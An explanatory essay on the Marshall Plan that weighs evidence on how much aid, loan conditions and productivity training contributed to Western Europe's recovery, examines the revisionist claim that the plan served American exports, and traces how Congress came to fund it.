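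Heikkilä believes the Americans deliberately kept the credits modest to avoid arousing Soviet suspicion, and that this helped keep Finland from becoming an open dispute in the Cold War. The money strengthened Finland's trade with the West, and the country's parliament and private firms survived. The credits did not bring Finland into the Western alliance, and its treaty with Moscow lasted until the Soviet Union collapsed.

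## How much did the money and know-how matter to recovery?

In 1946 income per head in Britain, France and Germany was at least a quarter below its pre-war level. By 1951 it was more than 10% above that level. De Long and Eichengreen, who compiled these figures, estimate that Western Europe took sixteen years to recover as far after the First World War. Marshall aid arrived in the middle of this revival, and many early accounts credited it with most of the recovery. Most economists now think the aid was too small to have caused the recovery directly. They still disagree about how much its conditions contributed, and newer research on Italy has found large effects on particular firms and provinces.

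### How large was the aid?

Between 1948 and 1951 the aid came to less than 3% of the recipients' combined national income and less than a fifth of their gross investment. Crafts puts the yearly average at around 2% of GDP, with wide differences between countries. Austria received aid worth 5.7% of its GDP and the Netherlands 4%. Italy, France and Belgium received a little over 2%, Britain 1.8%, West Germany 1.5% and Sweden 0.4%. West Germany's figure excludes a separate American programme for occupied areas, which gave the country more than the Marshall Plan did while both were running.

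The averages also don't show how much aid varied from year to year. In Italy, it ranged from about 6% of GDP down to about 1% (Martinez 2024, *It's not about the money*).

The economic historian Albrecht Ritschl notes in a 2008 encyclopedia article on the Marshall Plan that earlier American aid to Europe had been larger per year. But European governments couldn't count on that aid, because the United States could end it at any time. Although Congress voted on the Marshall Plan every year, the plan gave governments some basis for planning.

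### How much growth could the aid buy?

Crafts starts with a standard equation that economists use to divide growth among its sources:

ΔY/Y = α(ΔK/K) + β(ΔL/L) + ΔA/A

Y is a country's output, K is its capital (machines, buildings, railways), L is its labour and A is how efficiently it uses both. Each fraction is a yearly growth rate. The weight α is the percentage by which output rises when capital grows by 1% and nothing else changes, and β is the equivalent for labour. Economists usually set α at about 0.35.

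An imaginary country has an output of $100 billion a year and capital worth $200 billion, the ratio Crafts assumes for Europe. It receives $2 billion of aid a year and spends it all on machines it would not have bought otherwise, so its capital grows by an extra 1% a year. Multiplying that by 0.35 gives an extra 0.35 percentage points of annual growth. After four years of aid, the country is about 1.4% richer than it would have been, which is tiny compared with Western Europe's actual recovery.

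The real effect through investment could have been much smaller, since machinery and vehicles made up only 12% of what the aid bought. But food and fuel could also free up money for machines. A government that was given wheat could spend its own dollars on machine tools, or it could let people eat more bread. Economists had to look at what recipients did to find out how much of the aid ended up as investment.

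### Milward and the cross-country estimates

Alan Milward, the historian who doubted American political influence, argued similarly in his 1984 book that recovery was well under way in 1947 and that its pace would not have been very different without the Marshall Plan. The aid mainly let governments keep up the high investment they had already begun, instead of cutting it when their dollars ran out.

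Transport recovered early. By the last quarter of 1946, Western Europe's railways were loading 97% as much freight as before the war, and in 1947 they carried a quarter more than before the war, adjusted for distance. De Long and Eichengreen conclude that damaged track and missing rolling stock were no longer holding Europe back when Marshall aid began. But Western Europe's industrial output in 1947 was still only about 70% of its pre-war level, partly because German factories were producing so little.

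Barry Eichengreen and another economist, Marc Uzan, tested the effect of the money in a 1992 article by comparing countries that received different amounts. They looked for three ways in which aid could raise growth: it could pay for investment, allow more imports or let governments spend more. Crafts uses their results to work out the effect of aid worth 2% of GDP:

| Possible route | Change caused by the aid | Extra growth per year |
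|---|---|---|
| Investment | Up by 0.72% of GDP | 0.3 percentage points |
| Imports beyond what exports paid for | Up by 0.25% of GDP | None found |
| Government spending | None found | None found |

Only about 36 cents of each aid dollar became investment, but the growth effect is almost as large as in the imaginary country that invested every cent, because Eichengreen and Uzan estimated a much higher return on investment. Under the usual assumptions, a dollar of new capital raises output by about 17 cents a year. They found that in Western Europe it might have raised output by as much as 50 cents a year.

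De Long and Eichengreen apply these estimates to aid worth 3% of income and get half a percentage point of extra growth a year. By the end of the programme, that would have made Western Europe about 2% richer than without the aid.

Even this estimate may be too high. The ECA based aid on each country's dollar deficit, and a government that invested heavily would import more American machinery and run a larger deficit. Some countries may therefore have received more aid because they were investing, which would make aid look more effective than it was.

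### Did scarce materials matter more than the totals?

One ton of the right material could sometimes keep a whole factory running. Charles Mee, in an admiring history that De Long and Eichengreen quote, writes that Europe's largest tyre plant reopened and 10,000 people went back to work when Marshall Plan shipments of carbon black, a powder used in rubber, reached Birmingham. Calculations based on the total value of aid miss effects like this, because carbon black costs very little compared with the tyres it makes possible.

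De Long and Eichengreen tested the argument with coal, the scarcest material. During the Marshall Plan, Western Europe imported about 7% of its coal from the United States. They assumed that industries producing half of Europe's output needed coal and could not replace it or use it more sparingly. Without the American coal, those industries would have produced about 7% less, and total output would have fallen by about 3%.

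A coal shortage could also spread to other industries, because less coal means less steel and less steel means fewer machines. One estimate accounts for this by using a 1950 table of how much each Italian industry bought from the others. It found that losing all $72 million of Italy's Marshall Plan coal would have cut a year's industrial production by 6.8% and a year's transport by 7.3%. Farming and services would have carried on, so the total loss would have been 3.2% of one year's national output.

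They regard these figures as upper limits, since a real government would have sent its remaining coal to the steelworks first and asked households to heat fewer rooms. But this assumes that prices or officials could move coal to where it was most useful, and before 1948 they often failed to. Under price controls, some German factories paid their workers in goods they could barter, and others paid partly in coal diverted from power generation. In February 1947 a coal shortage shut down perhaps a fifth of the British industry that ran on coal or electricity. De Long and Eichengreen accept that the aid Europe received before the Marshall Plan may have done more to relieve shortages than the Plan itself.

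West Germany is the most likely exception. In a 1991 study of individual industries, the historians Knut Borchardt and Christoph Buchheim argued that Marshall Plan raw materials sped up the recovery of West German manufacturing, especially of cotton goods. Raw cotton made up 19% of the country's aid, compared with 11% for all recipients. They also stressed investment in electricity, which received about 18% of West Germany's counterpart funds.

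Ritschl takes this evidence seriously, but he also reports Eichengreen and Uzan's view that most such effects were probably temporary. A country that has lost factories or lacks materials can grow very fast while it makes up the loss. Getting cotton a year early brings the recovery forward a year, but the country may end up just as rich without it. The Marshall Plan could explain the two decades of rapid growth that followed only if it changed how European economies worked.

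### The case for conditions

De Long and Eichengreen believe the Marshall Plan helped Europe recover through the conditions attached to the aid. After the First World War, they note, Europe still had large foreign investments and Americans were eager to lend it money, but it recovered slowly, partly because its governments and social groups kept fighting over who should pay for the war. Coal output fell in 1921 when central banks pushed prices down, after France occupied the Ruhr in 1923, and during the British miners' strike of 1926.

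They describe this kind of conflict as a war of attrition. In a made-up example, a country produces goods worth 100, but its workers, business owners, pensioners and bondholders together claim goods worth 107.5. The government tries to satisfy everyone by printing money, so prices rise. Each group knows that someone must accept less but waits for another to give in.

Marshall aid worth 2.5 reduces the shortfall from 7.5 to 5, so the groups have to give up a third less. If they had claimed only 105, the same aid would have cut the shortfall from 5 to 2.5, and they would have had to give up half as much. The ECA also made it harder for governments that let inflation continue to get the money. In a related model, Eichengreen and Alessandra Casella argue that aid reduces the losses of the group that concedes first, which in France and Italy was the left. Crafts finds this plausible but hard to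 prove.

The French president Vincent Auriol recalled in his memoirs that the Americans held back counterpart funds in 1948 until a new government agreed to keep working towards a balanced budget. French officials were outraged, but they raised taxes. Counterpart funds gave the ECA little leverage in Britain, but the country lost its Marshall Plan timber allocation after the government began building public housing.

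Italy fits the argument less well. Its inflation peaked in 1947, and its central bank brought prices under control with tight money before any Marshall Plan shipments arrived. Donato Menichella, the governor of the Bank of Italy, gave some credit to earlier emergency aid and the prospect of more. Martinez cites the historian Chiarella Esposito, who found that the Italian government used most of its counterpart funds to support its own cautious policies, despite American pressure to spend more.

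### Could Europe have ended up like Argentina?

De Long and Eichengreen use Argentina to show what might have happened without the conditions. In 1929 it had about as many cars per person as France or Germany, and it was still as rich as continental Europe in 1950. But the Depression had destroyed Argentines' faith in foreign trade, and after the war Juan Perón's government tried to raise the living standards of city workers at the expense of farmers and exporters.

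Argentine government agencies bought farm produce at low prices, so farmers grew less of it, while city dwellers ate more, leaving less to export. By the early 1950s, the real value of Argentina's exports was 40% of its 1920s level, and the country was short of foreign currency. Perón used the available currency first to keep existing factories supplied and consumers satisfied, and last to buy new machinery. By 1960 Argentina was poorer than Italy, and its income per person was less than two-thirds that of France or West Germany.

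Western Europe in 1947 also had controlled prices, rationed imports, powerful workers' parties and recent experience of economic nationalism. But over the next few years its governments removed many controls and lowered trade barriers, as their agreements with the United States required. They also built large welfare states, which redistributed income through taxes and benefits and mostly left prices free to guide production.

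De Long and Eichengreen think the Marshall Plan also encouraged workers and employers to cooperate. Both can be richer later if workers accept smaller pay rises and their employer spends the savings on better machines. But the workers gain nothing if the employer keeps the money, so each side needs a reason to trust the other. American aid made accepting smaller rises early on less painful, and American officials supported non-communist unions that wanted to raise productivity. Between 1953 and 1973 Europe's economy grew by 4.8% a year, about twice as fast as before the war.

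They call this last effect "vital" but admit it is hard to measure. They note that the countries where Washington had the most influence grew fastest, with West Germany ahead of France and Italy, and Britain last. But this comparison covers only four countries, and West Germany had far more ground to make up than Britain.

Crafts is more cautious. He thinks the Marshall Plan's largest lasting benefit may have come from freer trade within Europe, which the European Payments Union helped to start. By one estimate, economic integration had raised European incomes by nearly 20% by the mid-1970s, many times the effect of the aid through investment. But he doubts that Europe needed the plan to achieve this. By the early 1950s, most countries except West Germany were increasingly able to open their economies without it. Spain did so in 1959 with help from the International Monetary Fund, and its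 annual growth rate rose by almost one percentage point.

He has similar doubts about cooperation between workers and employers. Sweden developed it without the Marshall Plan, and Italian wages stayed low because so many people were looking for work.

The Argentine comparison shows how much a government's policies can matter, but it can't show that France or Italy would have adopted Perón's policies without the Marshall Plan. De Long and Eichengreen themselves say that the Plan at most tipped the balance. Crafts adds that these countries had capable governments, skilled workers and long experience of market economies. On average, aid to developing countries has not raised their growth.

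### Roads and railways in Italian provinces

It is hard to isolate the effect of aid by comparing countries. Suppose that Italy received more aid than Sweden and also grew faster. The aid might explain the difference, but so might the countries' different currencies, governments and wartime losses. Provinces within Italy shared a currency and a national government, and had made the same promises to the United States. If provinces that received more money did better, those shared conditions cannot explain the difference.

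Bianchi and Giorcelli (2023), in *Reconstruction Aid, Public Infrastructure, and Economic Development*, compared Italian provinces by the value of the reconstruction grants they received. Farm output, especially of crops that spoil quickly, rose more where the grants let a province modernise its roads, railways and communications faster. This pattern suggests that better transport contributed to the gains, because peach growers benefit much more than wheat growers from getting their crop to market quickly.

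The same provinces bought more labour-saving farm machines, gained more industrial firms and added more jobs in industry and services. Northwestern University's Kellogg School, where Bianchi teaches, reports in a summary of the study that people and firms in these provinces also filed more patents. Giorcelli writes in a later paper, *Closing the Productivity Gap with the US* (2023), that the provinces' economic expansion lasted until the 2000s.

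This is hard to reconcile with De Long and Eichengreen's view that damage to infrastructure no longer held recovery back in 1948. But their railway figures cover Western Europe as a whole, and the war had damaged 70% of Italy's roads and left 45% of its railways unusable, according to a 2016 draft of Giorcelli's *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers*. Italy also spent about a third of its counterpart funds on transport and communications. A railway can carry as much freight as before the war and still be slow and unreliable, so modernising the railways may have helped long after engineers had repaired the bridges.

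Comparing provinces cannot show how much richer the aid made Italy as a whole. If a shoe factory opens in a province with a new road instead of in the next province, the first gains jobs that the second might otherwise have had. The comparison also leaves out anything that affected every province equally, such as a stable lira. A large difference between provinces can therefore be consistent with the small national effect that Eichengreen and Uzan found.

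### Why some loans worked better than others

A small part of the aid to Italy went to firms as loans for American equipment and materials, under the slogan "less macaroni, more machinery". Martinez used company accounts to compare three kinds of loan, matching firms that had looked similar beforehand:

| Loan | Start | Terms | Result for firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export-Import Bank | December 1947 | Raw materials or machinery, with terms that adapted to firms' needs | Higher long-run profits |
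| Marshall Plan dollar loans | December 1948 | American machinery only, strict paperwork and delays of up to a year | No benefit for firms that received only these |
| Marshall Plan lira loans | August 1949 | Faster delivery and more choice over what to import | Much larger gains than from the Export-Import Bank |

Firms had to repay all three, so the differences do not arise because some firms received gifts and others loans. Martinez concludes that getting the right equipment on time mattered most. A mill that needed looms in January gained little from looms that arrived in December, after its competitors had taken its customers. But matching cannot remove every difference between borrowers, and better-run firms may have been quicker to apply for the more flexible loans.

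### Study trips to American factories

The Productivity Program was the part of the Marshall Plan closest to sharing technology. It grew out of a US Bureau of Labor Statistics study of more than 200 factories in five European countries. American specialists found factories using production methods that the United States had used in the 1920s. Many European engineers did not know standard ways of moving materials, timing work or using powered hand tools. James Silberman, the Bureau official who designed the program, said after visiting factories in 1949 that poor management was a more serious problem than war damage.

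Between 1952 and 1958, about 24,000 Europeans went to the United States on 1,500 study tours, some of them after the main programme had ended. A team usually had 15 to 20 members from the same narrow industry and stayed for four to six weeks. In a typical week, it spent three days visiting plants, three days travelling and writing reports, and one day resting.

The organisers chose American plants that made similar products and were about as large as the European plants could hope to become in ten years. American experts made follow-up visits for up to three years.

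The visitors learned methods that the American government had taught its own military suppliers during the war. One course taught supervisors to break a job into standard steps and teach it to a new worker. Another covered motivating people and handling disputes, and a third covered improving how a job was done. The programme also lent money for advanced American machines that firms could not buy in Europe. One could wash and sterilise up to 200 bottles a minute, while a European machine took three minutes to wash 50 and did not sterilise them.

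The programme was cheap. Crafts puts its cost at $300 million over ten years, about 2% of Marshall aid. Giorcelli gives the same sum but in 2020 dollars, which would make the programme far smaller. But she also puts it at 1.5% of Marshall spending, which fits much better if the $300 million is in the prices of the time.

The people who ran the programme claimed that productivity rose by 25% to 50% in firms that had taken part in a tour. Crafts notes that a main source for this is Silberman himself, and that nobody at the time compared these firms with similar firms that had not taken part.

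Crafts also describes his study with Stephen Broadberry, which found that British industries covered by the programme's reports did not improve faster than others. Many British managers thought American methods would not suit them, workers could block changes they disliked, and weak competition allowed inefficient firms to survive.

### Training compared with machines

In Italy, a budget cut created a much better test. Giorcelli (2019), in *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers*, began with 6,065 manufacturing firms in five regions, all with 10 to 250 employees and eligible to apply for help. By mid-1951, 3,624 of them had applied for training in the United States, new machines or both.

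In December the United States cut the budget because of the Korean War. It kept the programme in only one province per region, choosing provinces that were typical of their region. A firm in Vicenza could still send its managers to America for training, while a similar firm elsewhere in Veneto that had also applied could not.

Giorcelli compared applicants that received help with applicants that lost it, using accounts from five years before the programme to fifteen years after. The two groups had looked alike before the cut. Comparing only firms that had applied avoids a common problem in studies of training, where ambitious firms are more likely to sign up and might have improved anyway.

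*How management practices drive firms' performance in the long run*, published by Microeconomic Insights, reports that within a year the firms whose managers had gone to America were 15% more productive than the firms that had missed out. After fifteen years the difference had reached 49.3% and was still growing. By then 90% of the trained firms were still in business, compared with 68% of the others.

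Machines helped less than training. In the 2016 draft, Giorcelli estimated that they raised productivity by 8.7% within five years and 19.8% within ten, after which the gains stopped growing. A faster machine is worth more in a factory that maintains it and keeps it supplied with work, and firms that received both training and machines did best. Giorcelli reports in a ProMarket article that after fifteen years their productivity had risen by 12.1% more than the sum of the separate gains from training and machines.

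More than nine in ten trained firms adopted the new methods within three years and were still using them fifteen years later. They serviced their machines regularly, kept track of orders, improved safety and spent more on marketing. As they grew, they found it easier to borrow, hired more managers and bought more equipment, so the training led to investment that the American government had not paid for.

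These productivity figures compare the value of a firm's sales with the labour and equipment it used, so they can rise when a firm charges higher prices. When Giorcelli allowed for this in the draft, the gains were smaller but followed the same pattern. Her results also apply only to small and medium-sized firms that applied for help. Firms that never applied were, on average, smaller and less productive.

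The new methods hardly spread to other Italian firms. Managers rarely changed jobs, and 88% of those who had visited the United States were still at the same company fifteen years later. They also had no reason to explain their methods to competitors. Italy as a whole therefore gained much less than the trained firms did.

### Did the United States lose its lead?

Giorcelli's later paper compares the Italian firms with the 2,638 American firms that hosted their managers. In 1951 the American firms were 52% more productive and twice as profitable, and had more than twice as many employees. The Italian firms had been falling further behind, but began to catch up in the first year of the programme.

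The size of this change is unclear because the paper gives two conflicting figures. In the abstract, Giorcelli reports that Italian productivity grew 7.8% more than American productivity over ten years, which would have reduced the American lead from 52% to about 41%. In the conclusion, she gives the figure as 7.8% per year, which would have put the Italian firms far ahead of their American hosts within ten years. Yet she describes the two groups as having become similar by 1960. She also calls the results correlations, because the American hosts were not assigned at random.

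American productivity kept growing while Europe was catching up. Her figures for the wider economy show it growing by 2.6% a year between 1948 and 1952 and by 2.5% between 1952 and 1958, while European growth rose to 3%. She did not estimate how the American hosts would have done without the visitors, so some may have lost sales to firms they had helped.

Limits on the exchange also protected the American hosts. They sometimes kept their newest methods to themselves, and most visitors came from much smaller firms. The Italian firms could use a better order-tracking system without taking it away from the Americans.

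Over the next two decades, Western Europe closed much of its productivity gap with the United States. The Productivity Program was only a small part of this. American companies also built factories in Europe, Europeans invested in education, and larger markets made American mass-production methods more profitable there. The countries catching up were allies whose recovery Washington had wanted.

### Economic and political effects

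None of these studies measures whether the aid made a country more likely to side with the United States. Aid that adds 2% to national income can have a much larger political effect, because a bread shortage may bring down a government even when the economy would have recovered by the next year. Ritschl reports the criticism that nearly half the aid went to buy political support in Britain and France, away from the places with the worst war damage. That allocation was poor for reconstruction but may have been effective in keeping friendly governments in office.

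A programme can also do a great deal for an economy without changing its politics. Italian managers began their study trips in 1952, three years after Italy joined NATO, so the training cannot explain the decision to join. Fast growth did not quickly win over the left's supporters either, since the Communists and Socialists together gained votes in 1953.

Ritschl thinks political agreements may also have caused some of the growth. Germany owed large wartime debts to the countries it had occupied, and it faced demands for reparations that could have been far larger than those after the First World War. Washington made Marshall aid conditional on suspending these claims for as long as Germany remained divided. The suspension and freer trade together let German factories replace American deliveries of coal, steel and machinery.

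## Was the plan a way to sell American exports?

When the Soviet Union turned down the Marshall Plan, it claimed that the United States only wanted to increase its exports. Some American historians later developed this charge more fully. Other historians call them revisionists because they rejected the standard account, in which Washington was simply reacting to Soviet aggression. If the revisionists are right, the aid was partly a subsidy to American business, and Washington might have given much less to partners that bought no American goods.

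### The open door

In 1899 and 1900 the American government sent notes asking the other great powers to keep China open to trade with everyone. *Open Door Interpretation* describes a view of these notes as a decisive statement of the forces behind American diplomacy for a century after 1865. William Appleman Williams was the best-known historian to hold this view. In *The Tragedy of American Diplomacy*, a 1959 book that became a bestseller, he argued that American leaders thought their country could prosper only by finding new markets abroad. They generally wanted access for American business rather than colonies. In his account, the Cold War began because the Soviet Union refused that access.

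Joyce and Gabriel Kolko took the argument further in *The Limits of Power* (1972). They thought Washington wanted to rebuild European capitalism in a form that suited American companies, and that European workers suffered for it. Targ (2015) quotes their verdict on France, where the government and the ECA found it "cheaper to crush a strike, split the unions, and repress the workers" than to raise living standards. De Long and Eichengreen describe much the same policy of low wages and high investment, but they see it as a bargain that later made workers richer. The Kolkos are right that French workers had little say in the policy. But the main French union federation split in December 1947, before the ECA existed, and largely over communist-led strikes.

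### How a gift could support sales

Clayton set out the economic argument early in 1947, in a draft for a speech by Truman. The United States had exported $10 billion of goods the year before and imported only $5 billion. Foreigners had to cover the $5 billion gap with reserves, loans or aid, and Europe was running out of reserves.

Suppose an Ohio company makes 100 lathes a year and sells 50 of them to France. When France runs out of dollars, the company loses half its orders and lays off workers. The workers then buy fewer clothes and cars, so other companies lay people off too. If the ECA instead pays for the 50 lathes with American taxpayers' money, French factories get their machines and the Ohio workers keep their jobs.

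Many Americans in 1947 remembered the Depression and expected another. In his May memorandum, Clayton warned of "markets for our surplus production gone, unemployment, depression". Truman said in June that European recovery would help American businessmen, farmers and workers export. The Nation's *The Triumph of Williams’s ‘Tragedy’* quotes Acheson still insisting in November 1949 that American exports "must be maintained at the highest possible level". A more recent revisionist, Curt Cardwell, puts the dollar gap at the centre of American policy in these years. According to one reviewer of his book, he thinks American leaders cared more about preserving an open world economy than about containing the Soviet Union.

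### Did the United States need the customers?

Giving goods away helps the giver's economy only if the workers and machines that made them would otherwise have been idle. If the Ohio company has a waiting list of American buyers, each lathe it sends to France is one an American factory must do without.

The American government's national accounts, in their later revised form, show how much exports of goods and services mattered:

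| Year | Exports as a share of output | Trade surplus as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 7.5% | 4.3% |
| 1948 | 5.6% | 2.0% |
| 1950 | 4.1% | 0.2% |

The American trade surplus was large enough to worry about. The Marshall Foundation's *A Usable Marshall Plan* (2014) puts the aid at 2% of American output in 1948 and 1.2% over the whole programme. That makes the 1948 aid about as large as that year's entire trade surplus, which fits the revisionist case well.

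But the surplus had already fallen by half between 1947 and 1948, and American unemployment stayed below 4% in both years. Consumer prices rose by more than 14% in 1947. Europe wanted wheat, coal, steel, fertiliser and farm machinery, which were all scarce in the United States.

About 70% of what Europeans spent from Marshall Plan funds went on American products, according to a passage in Tooze's *Chartbook 319*. That comes to 1.4% of American output in 1948, a rough upper limit on how much the aid raised American sales, since Europeans might have bought some of these goods without it. If they would have bought none, and if each lost dollar of sales had cost the economy another dollar through lay-offs, output would have fallen by about 3%. That would have been a recession, but a much smaller fall than in the Depression, when output dropped by about a quarter. Congress could have made up the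 lost sales by cutting taxes or spending the money at home.

Several economists made this point at the time. The writer Daniel Ford collects their statements in *The Clayton Theorem* (2006), an essay against the export explanation. In October 1947 the Harvard economist John Williams argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States was exporting too much. Calvin Hoover told the Senate that the goods would come out of Americans' own standard of living, not "some mythical surplus".

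A presidential committee led by Averell Harriman, the Secretary of Commerce, called it "nonsense" that Americans had to give goods away to stay prosperous. Harriman nevertheless told the Senate that the United States had an interest in restoring Europe as "a paying market". Both statements can be true, though Ford treats them as contradictory. American goods were scarce, so the country had no need to give them away to support its economy, but it could still want Europeans to be able to buy them later.

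The revisionists have a better case for 1949 than for 1947. A mild recession began in late 1948, after the aid had started, and unemployment rose to about 6% in 1949. Acheson made his remark about exports towards the end of that recession, so it is weaker evidence of why Marshall made his offer in 1947, when American factories were struggling to meet demand.

### The businesses that gained

Foreign customers can matter a great deal to one industry even when exports are a small part of the economy. When the Senate held hearings on the programme in early 1948, turpentine producers complained that their market was shrinking, and fruit growers wanted to send fresh fruit to Europe. Tobacco growers pointed out that they had a surplus, so shipping it abroad would not push up prices at home. Seamen's unions asked for American ships to carry the cargo, and Congress reserved half of it for American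 ships.

These groups competed for shares of a programme the administration had already proposed. Their success explains some of the rules in the Act better than it explains the decision to offer aid.

The 70% figure is also weak evidence that the plan was meant to sell American goods. The United States was the main country with food and machinery to spare, so Europeans would have spent much of the money there under any rules. The other 30% went to suppliers elsewhere, and an American government that cared only about exports would have had little reason to pay for Canadian wood pulp. Tooze responds to the export argument by arguing that the urgent problem in 1947 was Europe's shortage of dollars.

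### When exports and recovery conflicted

American officials had to choose between exports and European recovery when they planned the European Payments Union (EPU). They helped fund it even though its members kept quotas on American goods. According to Ritschl, Milward saw the Europe that emerged from the Marshall Plan as a largely protectionist bloc led by France. An American government whose main aim was to protect its current exports would probably not have paid for this.

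The ECA also helped Europeans make goods they had been buying from America. Western Europe's dollar deficit fell from about $8 billion at the start of the programme to about $2 billion in 1952, according to The American Interest. To close the deficit, Europeans had to buy fewer American goods, sell more to Americans, or both.

A revisionist can answer that Washington was thinking further ahead. The European Payments Union was meant to prepare European currencies for free exchange with the dollar, and it had largely done so by the time it closed in 1958. American companies gained a richer and more open market. This reasonably explains a long-term commercial interest, but a revisionist who argues it has given up the claim that Washington needed the aid to prevent an immediate slump.

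### What officials wrote and what they assumed

Ford calls Clayton's warning about a depression an anomaly. The warning takes up a few sentences of a three-page memorandum in a 284-page collection of State Department papers on the plan. Ford found only two mentions of the export argument in 1,466 pages of Senate testimony, one by Harriman and the other by Hoover, who rejected it.

The hearings are poor evidence of private motives. The administration needed votes from people who feared inflation, so its witnesses had good reason not to praise exports. It also often stressed the communist danger because that argument worked. The internal papers are more useful. The historian Melvyn Leffler concludes that American officials wanted above all to stop an enemy from using Europe's industry and manpower for war. But Clayton was an important figure, and Marshall's speech followed his memorandum closely.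 Marshall replaced Clayton's alarming list of consequences for the American economy with a remark that they "should be apparent to all".

Williams thought the record was thin because American leaders had "internalized" the need to expand abroad and so had no reason to keep writing it down. The New York Review of Books finds this unconvincing. People do leave their shared assumptions unstated, but if both a memorandum about exports and the lack of one count as support for Williams, no document could prove him wrong. A fairer test is what officials did when exports conflicted with another aim. With the EPU, they gave up exports for the time being.

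Not everyone on the left accepted the economic explanation either. In 1951, the Marxist Mattick argued that "inescapable power politics" had determined the aid, though he assumed Washington hoped its subsidies would one day turn into profitable business.

### Did the plan's design divide Europe?

Cox and Kennedy-Pipe revived part of the revisionist case in 2005, but they relied much less on exports. In *The tragedy of American diplomacy?* they argue that the conditions of the aid threatened Soviet influence in eastern Europe, because countries there would have had to turn their economies westwards. Stalin had treated the region as a sphere of influence, and he turned it into a tightly controlled bloc only after the Paris talks failed. The American economy was at least six times as large as the Soviet one, so in their view Washington had more freedom than Moscow to act differently. They also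 trace "rollback", the American policy of pushing communism out of eastern Europe, to the Marshall Plan.

Five historians replied in the same issue of the *Journal of Cold War Studies*. In *The Marshall Plan as Tragedy*, Trachtenberg argues that the United States did very little rollback. Its first paramilitary operation sent a handful of people into Albania in October 1949 and ended in disaster. A serious attempt at rollback would have needed a much stronger army, but in the late 1940s American officials felt too weak even to land troops on the Italian mainland if the communists seized power there. He adds that Cox and Kennedy-Pipe themselves conclude that Washington cared mainly about rebuilding western Europe.

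In *The Advent of Neo-Revisionism?* (2005), Günter Bischof objects that they ignore Germany. At the Potsdam conference in July 1945, the Allies agreed that each would take most of its reparations from its own zone. A British official warned there that a line across the middle of Europe would have consequences far beyond reparations. In May 1946 Lucius Clay, the American deputy military governor, stopped reparations deliveries to the Soviet zone. The division of Germany was therefore under way well before Marshall's speech.

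This is a strong objection to blaming the Marshall Plan, but a weaker defence of American policy as a whole. Bischof himself reports growing agreement among historians that American and British decisions triggered the division of Germany. His evidence places part of the American responsibility before the plan.

He also shows that American officials disagreed. Charles Kindleberger and Walt Rostow, two economists at the State Department, wanted an economic organisation for the whole of Europe, but the department's political officers opposed it. Even Kindleberger was relieved when Molotov left Paris, because he had feared that the Soviet Union would join and smother the programme. So an offer can come partly from people who sincerely want to include a rival and still depend on the rival's refusal.

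Bischof ends with the historian Thomas McCormick, a leading revisionist of the 1960s who later called the Marshall Plan arguably "the most innovative piece of foreign policy in American history". McCormick could hold that view and still believe that American leaders wanted open markets.

### How the offer looked from abroad

Western Europe could benefit from the aid even if it also served American interests. A French mill could use free cotton whether Washington sent it to contain communism or to help American cotton farmers. Sixteen governments decided that the goods were worth the conditions. A commercial interest could even reassure them, since a donor that expects to gain from its partners' recovery has a reason to keep paying.

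America's interest in exports made the offer easier to attack. The Soviet news agency TASS said the United States was looking for markets before its next economic crisis. In October 1947 *Time* reported that many Europeans seemed to think the plan was a way to save America from collapse. The following January the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee asked Marshall how he would answer the claim that the programme would enslave the countries it was supposed to free. Marshall replied that it was no "conspiracy for economic imperialism". He told the Senate that he did not expect much gratitude. Washington now openly presents its AI offer to other countries as an export programme, which invites the same suspicion.

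The suspicion that the United States needed to sell its exports could also mislead a government about its bargaining power. Early in 1945 Stalin authorised Molotov to accept an American loan to help the United States through the economic crisis that Soviet leaders expected. Varga relied on the same theory in June 1947 when he advised holding out for credits without conditions. But that summer the demand for American steel and wheat was greater than the supply.

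## How did Congress come to pay for it?

The shortages of steel and wheat in 1947 also made the Marshall Plan hard to sell to American voters, because each shipload sent abroad could push up prices at home. Republicans had won both houses of Congress the previous November after promising lower taxes and less spending, and they hoped to win the presidency in 1948. Truman, a Democrat, wanted them to approve $17 billion over four years, most of it for gifts to foreign countries. Arthur Vandenberg, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, predicted that Marshall would have "a helluva time down here on the Hill".

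Opponents said the plan would cost every man, woman and child in America $129. That figure fits the $19 billion the Europeans had requested better than Truman's $17 billion. The Congressional Research Service lists other complaints, including that the money would go "down a rat hole" and that teachers, disabled veterans and the old would lose the increases they had long sought. Some of these groups had a strong claim. A Gallup article in the Congressional Record (1948) for 1 April put the average teacher's pay at less than $45 a week. That day, the Senate took up the House's version of the aid bill and also debated federal money for schools.

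### Reports, tours and a winter's aid

Truman met congressional leaders on 22 June 1947, and the meeting led to three committees. Julius Krug, the Secretary of the Interior, studied whether the country had enough raw materials for a large aid programme. Edwin Nourse, the chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers, studied what more exports would do to American production and prices. Harriman's committee, which Vandenberg had suggested, studied Europe's needs. Its many industrialist members made it harder to call the plan socialist.

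All three reported that autumn. Krug found that the country could support a large programme, though wheat, steel and some other goods would be scarce. Nourse pointed out that the economy had already coped with very large exports. Harriman's committee estimated the cost at $12 billion to $17 billion.

Opponents used the Harriman report too. In a Senate debate on 12 March 1948 (Congressional Record, 1948), James Kem, a Republican from Truman's state of Missouri, cited the committee's doubt that Europe could afford to invest as much as it planned. Robert Taft of Ohio, one of the most powerful Republicans in the Senate, quoted a committee member who had said the aid would equal only about 6% of the recipients' national incomes in its first year. Taft concluded that Europe's recovery depended mainly on Europeans, although he accepted that a little aid in the right place could clear a bottleneck.

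The House formed its own committee of eleven Republicans and eight Democrats, known as the Herter Committee after Christian Herter, the Massachusetts Republican who led it. Most of its members sailed for Europe in late August, and some visited 22 countries in six weeks. They came home worried about the strength of the communist parties, but were still considering a loan of $12 billion rather than a gift of $19 billion. One member, James Richards, called it a "great tragedy" that Europeans did not know how much aid they had already received. The committee later recommended that recipients publicise the aid, and the agreements of 1948 required them to do so.

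The committee's final report ran to 889 pages and came out four weeks after Truman had signed the Act, so any influence the committee had on the vote came from its trip and from shorter reports in November. It did not win over all its own members, one of whom, Charles Vursell of Illinois, warned in March 1948 that the plan might ruin the government's finances. But he was only one of more than 214 members of Congress, about two-fifths of the total, who had visited Europe by the autumn of 1947.

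Congress first had to vote on emergency aid for the winter. Truman requested nearly $600 million to last until the end of March, according to a collection of documents from the Marshall Foundation (2014), and Congress granted most of it. The vote let Republicans support aid without committing to four years of it, and the March end date set a deadline for the larger bill.

### The Committee for the Marshall Plan

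Public opinion was also changing. In early autumn 1947 only half of Americans had heard of the Marshall Plan, and many of those opposed it. By December two-thirds had heard of it and only 17% opposed it.

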